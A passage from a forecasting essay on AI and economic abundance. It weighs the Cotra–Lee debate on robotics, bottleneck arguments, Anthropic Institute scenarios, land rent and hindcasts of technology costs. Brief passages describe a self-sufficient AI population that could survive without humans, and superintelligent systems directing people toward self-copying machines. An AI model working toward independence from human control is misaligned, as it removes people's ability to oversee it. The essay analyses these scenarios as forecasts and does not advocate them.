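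A delay of this kind also makes a high correlation a disadvantage. In the table's best case for a five-year gap, A had a 99 percent chance of coming first. If a government then blocks A alone for six years, B's central date falls a year before A's, and A's chance of coming first drops to 33 percent. With unrelated errors it would drop only to 44 percent, because the two errors would more often differ by enough to offset B's one-year lead.

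A reader can find every step of a long scenario convincing and still reasonably doubt the whole sequence. Six milestones in sequence have five links between them. If each link is 90 percent likely to hold, independently of the others, the probability that the whole order is right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. If the links are not independent, the probability could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 percent, if they always fail together.

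### Does thinking have to lead robotics by much?

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee have debated the most important link, from cognitive to physical work. They disagree about how soon there could be what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough chips, factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

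Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he thinks robots will still lack adequate bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body works for decades and repairs itself. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless in most jobs, however good its software. Six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship, whose delivery robots were already carrying lunches around a university campus, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are not everywhere. Once a humanoid prototype can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce a hundred million or a billion affordable ones.

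Cotra thinks today's robots are more likely held back by their AI than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs useful almost at once, and manufacturers would already be producing them in growing numbers. Her ten-year figure also assumes that companies automate software and physical production at the same time. So she expects robotics to follow soon after cognition, while Lee expects a long wait.

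The production estimates favour her on one point. Denain and Rivière think makers could reach between 1.5 and 10 million humanoids a year three years after the jump in demand. If output then doubled every year, makers would have built the first hundred million robots roughly six to eight and a half years after the jump, sooner than Lee's ten to twenty. But this assumes that the robots can do most manual work and keep working, which Lee doubts. If they wear out quickly, the number in use could be much smaller than the number built.

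Lee also argues that, for most tasks, it is cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and have a person carry parts to it than to buy a humanoid that can do both. Firms would then automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire someone for the rest. The remaining tasks are scattered across the world, in places such as mines, crawl spaces and the tops of telephone poles, so even a highly automated economy might need millions of people to do them. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually take over these tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Neither has decisive evidence, but both would watch how good robot hands become, how many humanoids makers build, and what those robots cost to buy and repair.

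Lee's and Cotra's medians for full AI self-sufficiency are about forty years apart, but both put AI that directs people before AI that can do without them. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. This is close to Forethought's first stage, and Cotra had proposed a version of the same milestone herself.

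Cotra also describes a route on which ordinary robots hardly matter. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and existing robots in laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee finds it plausible that replacing people will require a new technology of this kind, but expects it to take decades to develop. This route still puts machine thinking before physical abundance, but it skips cheap robot labour, the second step in most abundance timelines.

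The debate therefore supports the view that AI will master cognitive work before physical work, but it doesn't show that the gap has to be long. A gap of ten years or more requires Lee to be right about bodies. If robots instead lack good enough brains, the AI that can do all cognitive work may also be able to control a hand, and useful robots could follow as fast as factories can build them.

### Orders that are safe because they say little

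The order Cotra and Lee agree on is hard to get wrong. An AI population that could run mines and chip factories without people could also run them with people's help, so the weaker ability can't arrive after the stronger one. The same is true of the three milestones in Planned Obsolescence. Before a field reaches adequacy, its work would stop completely without people. Losing the AI could not do more harm than that, so the field cannot reach parity first. A forecaster who predicts this order has only repeated the definitions. She might not even be able to confirm it because, as Cotra notes, nobody would hand research over to AI as soon as it could just barely cope, so people might not notice when it reached adequacy.

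"Thinking before physical work" has the opposite fault when stated without definitions, because history seems to contradict it. Machines wove cloth long before they wrote essays. Factories were buying robotic arms in large numbers in the 1990s, decades before the present AI systems, and now buy about 570,000 a year. The claim holds only for general-purpose machines, which can do most of the tasks a person could, so the timeline's order is meaningful only if it is explicitly limited to such machines.

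A forecaster can make an order more informative by adding a minimum gap. Instead of predicting only that cheap robots will follow capable AI, she could predict that at least three years will pass between the first AI system that can control a humanoid as well as a person controls their own body and the first year in which makers build a million humanoids. That would help the battery maker, who could wait for the first event before committing to the larger factory. But a prediction with a minimum gap is also much easier to get wrong. If the expected gap is five years, each date has a standard deviation of five years, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second event has a 99 percent chance of coming after the first but an 81 percent chance of coming at least three years after it. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of a gap of at least three years is only 61 percent.

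## The case that bottlenecks decide both the dates and the order

Both events in that forecast concern what machines can do and how many of them are built. A sceptic can accept both and still doubt that households will live much more cheaply. Sceptics argue that slow steps after an invention, such as testing, retraining and regulation, determine when anyone benefits from it, and that goods machines can't make more of keep the cost of living high. If so, a trend in AI capability helps date the invention rather than its benefits, and things may become cheap in a different order from the one in which AI masters tasks.

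### From invention to everyday use

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the view that bottlenecks decide the dates. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies greatly but over decades. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, habits and laws to change. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool.

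Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who switched to it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody could have used the efficiency of generators to predict when those changes would happen.

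Testing adds more delay where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on information that wouldn't be available when a hospital needed a warning. The need for safety has also slowed self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars spent more than two decades on a comparable loop of practice and improvement, because they had to make each version safe enough to drive on harder roads before it could learn from them.

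Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to reach different sectors at different times, which weakens predictions about the order of events as well as their dates. Suppose hospitals need ten years to approve a diagnostic system and warehouses need one year to approve a robot. Physical labour could then become cheap in warehouses before expert judgement became cheap in hospitals, even if AI had mastered diagnosis first.

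The essay's argument that change will take decades rests largely on a few historical comparisons. One objection is that an owner had to rebuild a factory to benefit from electricity, but a firm can add an AI feature to software it already uses. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that instant access to a tool is different from integrating it into work. They also explain that they find little middle ground with *AI 2027* because the two camps disagree about what drives events. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect capability to drive them, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect deployment to set the pace however fast capability grows.

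### Which trend measures the automation of work

Ege Erdil accepts more of the optimists' premises. In 2025, as a researcher at Epoch AI, he gave a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, and about a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. His main objection is that forecasters who extrapolate from how impressive AI systems are don't know how impressive a system must be to do most remote jobs. Labour's share of American income measures automation more directly, but extending that trend puts full automation a century or more away.

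Erdil settles on the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and sets the threshold at what the world pays for remote work. American jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year. He scales this up to the world, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs elsewhere, and gets roughly $20 trillion. Nvidia sold about $100 billion of chips in 2024, so its revenue has to grow 200-fold, or double 7.6 times, to reach the threshold.

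The arrival date depends on how the growth rate changes. If revenue doubles every year, the wait is seven to eight years. If the growth rate drops by 30 percent with each doubling, which is close to Erdil's own forecast, the wait is about 33 years. If revenue grows by the same amount every year, as it had in the two years before he wrote, the wait is centuries. He expects some slowdown because growth in young industries usually slows. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold.

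Nvidia's revenue is an imperfect measure too, since it measures what companies spend on AI rather than how much work AI takes over. If each chip did more work over time, automation could grow much faster than chip sales. But Erdil found that AI revenue per chip had stayed flat since ChatGPT's release, at roughly $10,000 a year per Nvidia H100-equivalent chip, despite much better models. He also expects AI's speed advantage to shrink as tasks become more like ordinary human work. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step tasks done by AI agents.

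Erdil's argument also reverses part of the order in *AI 2027*. AI research needs ideas and also chips to run experiments, so he expects it to accelerate sharply only after AI has automated much of the economy. He gave about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, progress in AI algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in the stock of chips. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is some evidence against him, though that speedup is much smaller than tenfold.

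### Free tasks and weak links

Economists have a more exact version of the bottleneck argument. The growth economist Charles Jones studies what happens when production needs many different tasks and some of them, which he calls weak links, stay slow. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms substitute one task for another when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, when one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms increase their relative use of it by only about 0.5 percent.

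Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, use this value. With equally important tasks, output then behaves like the average speed on a journey with equal legs. If a driver could cross three legs out of ten in no time at all, the journey would take 70 percent as long, so her average speed would rise by a factor of 1/(1 - 0.3), or 1.43. In the same way, making a share f of tasks free multiplies output by

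1/(1 - f),

provided that the remaining tasks get no more workers or machines than before. If everyone and everything released from the free tasks moves to the others without loss, the factor becomes 1/(1 - f)².

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if nothing moves | Output if everything released moves |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
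| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Real economies would fall between the two columns, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight. In both columns, the last tasks matter most. Automating the first 30 percent of tasks adds less than half to output if no workers change jobs, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. The date of general abundance therefore depends mainly on the tasks that AI masters last, and forecasters have the least data about those tasks.

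The sceptics' ceiling is as uncertain as the optimists' growth rates, because this arithmetic is sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.8, making 30 percent of tasks free would multiply output by 4.2 even if no resources moved to other tasks, and at 1 or above there would be no ceiling. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates fall both above and below 1. Their value of 0.5 goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and Jones assumes an even lower value in work with Christopher Tonetti.

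### Three conditional paths to 2030

Korinek and colleagues put this mechanism into a model of the American economy. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. In the model, AI can affect only the first group's tasks. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it in a tenth of the cases where they could, so AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the work. They follow three paths from that starting point and don't assign probabilities to them.

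| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (the product) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
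| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage | +0.4% | -0.3% | -11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

On the extreme path, AI's share of the work grows from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years, which means doubling about every nine and a half months on average. The share doubles every thirteen and a half months on the substantial path and every 28 months on the modest one. Even the extreme path is slower than the growth in METR's time horizons, which double every four months. The difference shows how much delay the model allows between capability and use.

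Weak links limit the gains on the extreme path. Labour makes up 60 percent of costs in the model and AI does 30 percent of labour's tasks, so the work AI does accounts for 18 percent of all costs. That work raises measured productivity by 13 percent. Even if AI did it for free, the model's formula would give a gain of only 49 percent. Research is another weak link. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than on the path without AI, partly because physical tasks still limit research. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound, because their model leaves out some ways research and automation could feed each other. The model includes any speed-up of AI research only through its assumptions about how capable AI becomes.

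Another bottleneck is the supply of capital. In the main version of the model, capital such as computers and data centres expands fairly easily as returns rise. If capital is much harder to add, GDP on the extreme path ends 21 percent above the no-AI level instead of 32 percent, and the average wage ends 9 percent below its no-AI level. The wage is lower because workers lose tasks to machines without gaining many new machines to work with.

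The split into two kinds of worker is crude. Korinek and colleagues mention nursing as a job a displaced software engineer might eventually take, yet they classify registered nurses as cognitive workers. Anthropic's companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, reports that some economists who read an early draft thought the extreme path was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The Institute belongs to a company that sells AI, but all three of its paths put GDP growth in 2030 far below the 70 percent a year in *AI 2040*'s scenario for that decade. The paths also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

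### Why cheap production need not mean cheap living

On the extreme path the economy produces a third more than it would without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher because nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Households that live on wages are no closer to abundance on average, and those of cognitive workers are further from it. Care workers, cleaners and builders are in the group whose wages rise by 33.6 percent, so if prices follow wages, an hour of care would cost a third more than it would without AI. A cognitive worker who earns 11.5 percent less would have to work about 51 percent longer to buy that hour of care.

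Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. As machines make some work more productive, wages rise across the economy, including in jobs where a person still has to spend as much time with each child or patient. Those services become more expensive relative to everything else, and a larger share of spending goes to them.

Land raises a different problem, because higher wages don't attract more of it. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and ordinary resources that people can either consume directly or use to make the automated good. The model's main result is

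rent on land = k × (M - E),

where M is the total of ordinary resources, E is the amount that goes into the automated good, and k is a constant that reflects how much people value land relative to other consumption. Rent rises if automation reduces E, because people then bid the freed resources against each other for the same land. If the automated good becomes so attractive that people spend more on it in total, despite its lower price, rent falls.

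In an economy with M = 100 and k = 1, people at first spend 40 on the automated good, which leaves 60 for other consumption and makes rent 60. Total income, including the rent that landowners receive, is 160, and the automated good and land together take 62.5 percent of it. If automation then cuts spending on the automated good to 10, rent rises to 90 and income to 190, so the two together still take 52.6 percent. The automated good is almost free, but most of the saving has gone into rent. Land ownership also matters, because with these preferences a household with average purchasing power but no land gets half the average amount of land services once spending on the automated good has settled.

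The price of a resource in fixed supply can still fall. In one of Song's simulations, better technology lets the same chips do ever more work, and the income their owners earn from scarcity falls almost to zero. In another, a hard cap on throughput continues to limit output, and that income rises by about a third. A limited grid connection would be the second kind of bottleneck if data centres could use more power than it supplied.

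Song's preprint is purely theoretical, and all its numbers come from synthetic simulations. Song discloses heavy use of AI tools and states that the proofs still need a final manual check. The result about rent also depends on the special assumption that people divide the money they have left after buying the automated good between land and other things in fixed proportions.

The cost of land could limit how far housing costs fall. If land accounts for half the cost of housing (an illustrative share), free construction and upkeep would cut housing from 33.4 percent of American household spending to 16.7 percent. Housing alone would still exceed the threshold of a tenth used earlier. Governments can allow taller buildings to fit more housing on the same land, and better transport can bring distant land within reach. But how far these changes go depends on planning law and public works, and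 a learning curve for robots can't be used to predict when either will change.

### Nordhaus's tests

If machines were about to replace most ordinary inputs to production, economic statistics should show early signs. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because computing and information can substitute for everything else. On the supply side, the signs would be that productivity growth speeds up and that capital takes a rising share of income and grows faster relative to output. On the demand side, he asked whether consumers shift their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they don't, slow-growing sectors will come to dominate the economy and slow its growth.

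Most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share of income had risen, and so had the share of information technology in the capital stock, but too slowly to suggest that a take-off was near. Nordhaus concluded that it could be a century or more away. His data mostly predate large language models, so the results show that earlier computing hadn't brought the economy close to a singularity, but they don't settle what present AI will do.

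The Anthropic Institute's paths roughly show what a positive result would look like. On the extreme path, measured productivity grows by 7.3 percent a year by 2030 instead of 1 percent, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent, and the capital stock grows about 18 percent relative to output. Changes of that size would almost certainly show up in official statistics. On the modest path, productivity growth reaches 1.2 percent and capital's share 40.6 percent, changes too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. But almost all of the divergence between the paths comes after 2027, so normal growth until then wouldn't rule out the extreme path.

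### Whether AI can clear the bottlenecks

Optimists reply that a bottleneck is only a task that machines can't do yet. In his 2024 paper, Korinek argued that once AI and robots can replace labour entirely, people can produce more of every input, so no fixed factor holds back growth. He has since co-authored the scenarios in which weak links hold it back. The two positions are compatible because, in a footnote to the 2024 paper, he writes that the robots it assumes will probably take longer than five years, which is beyond the later paper's horizon.

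Weak links also give firms a growing reason to remove them, because in the model the tasks left to people take a growing share of spending. If the model's productivity formula is extended beyond the cases in the original work, productivity would rise about 2.6 times if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, and 6.25 times if machines also did all physical work at no cost. The second step adds more than the first, so a forecaster who expects robot numbers to double every year can reasonably expect physical work to stop being the bottleneck soon after capable robots arrive.

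This reply is much weaker when the bottleneck is land. Korinek's formula for the economy before the Industrial Revolution includes land as the scarce factor, but his formula for the age of AGI leaves it out. If the AGI formula included land, machines could multiply until they ran short of space, as people once did, and landowners would collect much of the gain. Automation also can't grant planning permission or shorten the years it takes to observe a drug's long-term effects in patients. It may, however, help people prepare a better application or design a better trial.

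### How fast people have taken up AI

Both sides cite the speed of adoption so far. In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI pointed out that people already have ChatGPT on their phones, so a new capability can reach them as a feature of a product they know. AI can also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's systems, or by telling users that it can now do something it failed at before. Competition also pushes firms to adopt AI, because a rival that relies on it can offer a similar service for less. Sevilla and Edelman expected slowdowns to come mainly from building data centres and training models, and they thought economic growth of 10 percent a year by 2035 was achievable.

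The early figures support either side, depending on whether one counts users or hours of use. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But *AI as Normal Technology* points out that most of these people used generative AI rarely. It took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers had also cost far more than a chatbot account.

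Later evidence shows the same gap between how many use AI and how much they use it. In Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues, 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. These firms tended to be larger and accounted for 32 percent of employment. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. This falls within the 2024 range for working hours, but the two measures are too different to show a trend. The way people use AI favours the optimists more. People delegate a whole task in about half of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but in about three quarters of its use through the interface that software developers build on. Firms that have connected AI to their own systems may therefore hand over more of the work.

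Other reports from 2026 are just as mixed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June policy framework that adoption was still at an early stage, but also that entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations had already seen weaker employment growth. In September, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, noted that business spending on AI was falling. Businesses may have been disappointed with AI, or they may have been paying less for the same use, since the price of a given level of AI has dropped quickly.

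Americans expect AI to be highly capable but only partly used. In a survey of 10,980 adults in August 2026, Korinek and colleagues found that the median respondent thought AI would handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but that people would use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. From these answers, the model calculated a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial path.

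In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that even amazing AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it. Measuring AI use may also settle the dispute sooner than measuring GDP. On the model's curves, AI would do about 4.5 percent of the economy's work by mid-2027 on the extreme path and about 1.9 percent on the modest one. Researchers could detect that difference if they asked workers in a survey how many hours of their work AI had done, not only whether their firm used it.

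## How well past trends have predicted later costs and capabilities

A prediction for ten years from now usually depends on some trend continuing until then. Nobody can check yet whether the trends in AI or humanoid robots will last that long, but researchers have checked trends in older technologies by hindcasting. They fit a trend to the data available in a past year and compare its forecast with what happened later.

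*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas in this way on 62 technologies, from transistors and industrial chemicals to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years for each. The formulas were Wright's law, Moore's law, Goddard's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, and two combinations, Wright's law with Goddard's and Wright's law with Moore's. Goddard's law uses the current year's production, so it attributes falling costs to economies of scale instead of experience.

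Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was a close second. Nordhaus had proposed combining the two. His formula fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A formula with more adjustable parts can fit random fluctuations as if they were part of the trend, so adding factors until the curve passes through every point may make its forecasts worse.

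Wright's and Moore's laws predicted about equally well because production of nearly every technology grew roughly exponentially, which makes the two equivalent. The test therefore can't show which would do better if AI set off a sudden manufacturing boom. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of technology matters far more than the choice of formula.

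The uncertainty in forecasts of solar costs grows quickly. Using prices up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom in 2020 and about 27 times in 2030. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis set a target of 2 cents for their third phase. The central forecast reaches that target in 2030, but at the top of the range electricity would still cost more than five times as much. These forecasts exclude the cost of storage.

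### Why errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because a year of bad luck leaves the cost higher from then on. In its simplest form the result is

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m),

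where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term, τ, comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, so it would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The second comes from estimating the trend wrongly. If the slope is slightly off, the forecast is twice as far out after twice as many years, and squaring the error gives τ². A longer record averages over more shocks, so this term shrinks as m grows.

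The table gives the typical error, the square root of the formula, in multiples of K.

| Years ahead | 6 years of data (m = 5) | 16 years of data (m = 15) | 41 years of data (m = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

A forecast ten years ahead from six years of data is as uncertain as one twenty years ahead from 41 years of data.

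Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Unusually fast or slow progress in one year tends to carry over into the next, so the shocks cancel less than independent ones would. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years there was some sign that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

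Dividing an error in cost by the yearly rate of improvement gives the error in the date. Technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more, and K was typically about three quarters of the yearly rate. With the allowance for runs of good and bad years, the date of a milestone forecast for ten years from now has a standard deviation of about five and a half years if the record covers six years, and about three and a half if it covers 41. Solar modules fluctuated more than most, and on Farmer and Lafond's figures their standard deviation is about seven years even with 33 yearly changes in the record. A module price forecast for 2036 could easily be reached in 2029 or 2043. Even a long trend therefore supports a range of years rather than a single date, and the range is wider than most dated timelines suggest.

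Forecasters can use the same method to estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose a rival to solar modules costs a third as much and its price never changes. If the price of solar falls about 10 percent a year, the two prices should meet after 11 years, when solar has an even chance of being cheaper. After 20 years that chance is still only about 78 percent. To predict with confidence that one technology will be cheaper in a given year, a forecaster therefore needs the price trends to cross long before that year.

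*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise for Wright's law with 51 technologies. Even using the actual later production figures, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which would add error to a dated forecast.

Their version of the error formula gives wider errors for any timeline that predicts a boom. If cumulative production has grown steadily in the past and then starts growing twice as fast, the part of the squared error that comes from misjudging the slope quadruples. For a ten-year forecast from six years of data, the typical error rises from 5.5 to 9.5 times K. Faster growth moves the technology further down the curve in the same ten years, so a small mistake about the slope produces a larger error in the forecast.

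### Solar, batteries and the experts

A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of solar, wind and batteries have fallen by roughly 10 percent a year for several decades. They used Wright's law to forecast each technology's costs from a series of past years, with error ranges, and most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95 percent ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because their record was short and volatile.

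The models that inform climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the decade, compared with the 23 percent implied by the average projection. Many of these models also used Wright's law, but the modellers limited how fast solar could spread and set "floor costs" below which costs could not fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent survey, reports that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

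Jing Meng and colleagues compared trend models with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They checked forecasts for six energy technologies from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article about the study from CMCC, where one of its authors works. The article also describes the limits of the test, which covered at most ten years and only technologies whose costs are related.

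Expert forecasts and model-based forecasts both underestimated progress in most of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies and social and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector. If so, one cause made several technologies cheaper than expected at once, and a shared error of this kind leaves the order of milestones unchanged.

These results support Kurzweil's complaint that specialists are too cautious, but only for some technologies. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for decades, so adjusting them towards faster progress would have made them worse. Overconfidence is a more general fault than caution. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that actual values too often fall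 outside the ranges experts give, which is a reason to widen the ranges without shifting them in either direction.

### Technologies that never got cheaper

Nuclear power and practical solar power both appeared in the 1950s. Solar modules became more than two thousand times cheaper, while nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Slow adoption can't explain the difference. In the 1970s nuclear power was spreading about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have in recent decades, according to Way and colleagues, but its costs still rose. A timeline's forecast of rapid growth in robot production is therefore not enough to show that robots will get cheap.

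Nuclear power is unusual because its costs rose, but according to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation rather than falling. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890 because better mining has only made up for seams that are harder to reach. Carbon capture has been in commercial use for 50 years without getting cheaper.

The hindcasts mostly leave out technologies that did not clearly improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. They judged significance from each technology's complete record, including the years being forecast, so a forecaster at the time could not have excluded nuclear power on those grounds. The error formula therefore describes technologies that we already know kept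 improving. Lafond and colleagues also warn of a strong bias in their own data, which come from published learning curves, because products that never got cheaper are less likely to have a curve published.

A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the chance that a new technology will belong to the improving group and how fast its costs will fall if it does. Abundance timelines usually include only the second estimate.

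### What the robot data can support

The public record for humanoid robots is very short. Unitree cut its price from over $50,000 to $27,300. Assuming cumulative output doubled every six months, as Denain and Rivière found for yearly output, the price fell by about 26 percent per doubling if the cut took 12 months, or 18 percent if it took 18 months. The 20 percent rate that forecasters borrow from solar panels lies between these two figures.

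The match is encouraging but is weak evidence. Two prices from one company give only one change, and Farmer and Lafond's method needs at least four yearly changes to estimate an error from the data. A company can also cut prices to win customers without cutting its costs. Learning rates also vary widely between technologies. Estimates by Lafond and colleagues imply rates of about 5 percent for wind turbines, 23 percent for solar panels and 44 percent for transistors. Making a robot five times cheaper would take about 33 doublings of output at the wind-turbine rate and fewer than three at the transistor rate.

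Even if forecasters knew the learning rate, they would still have to choose whose experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, which come in several variants and have parts that may get cheaper for different reasons. One forecaster might assume that makers everywhere learn from each other, and another that each region or variant learns separately. The paper finds that such choices, all of them defensible, lead to materially different projected costs at the same learning rate.

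The same problem arises with robots, where the predicted cost depends on which machines count as experience. In 2025 makers built about 16,000 humanoids and 81,000 four-legged robots, which have similar motors, batteries and sensors. Suppose they now build another million humanoids, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 percent, and robots built before 2025 are ignored. If only humanoids count, cumulative output doubles six times and the cost of a $50,000 robot falls by 74 percent, to about $13,000. If the four-legged robots count too, the starting total is six times as large, so output doubles only 3.5 times and the cost falls by 54 percent, to about $23,000.

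It may be possible to estimate learning rates without a long record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit must be customised, then use the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, 83 to 100 percent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. A humanoid robot would probably get mixed ratings, because its complex design suggests slow learning, but a factory can make many copies of the same model, which suggests fast learning. The method would still give a range to start from, which the price data can't yet provide.

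### Short records and a change of pace in AI

AI capability has a longer record than humanoid robots, but it is still short. METR's time horizons begin with models from 2019, which gives about seven yearly changes. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the estimated trend depends only on the first and last points and the time between them, so twenty more models released within the same seven years would improve the measurement of those two points but would not lengthen the record.

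*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a much easier test. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and their forecast ranges covered all the actual values up to 2018. They had 44 years of data and looked only four years ahead, while abundance timelines often look much further ahead with much less data.

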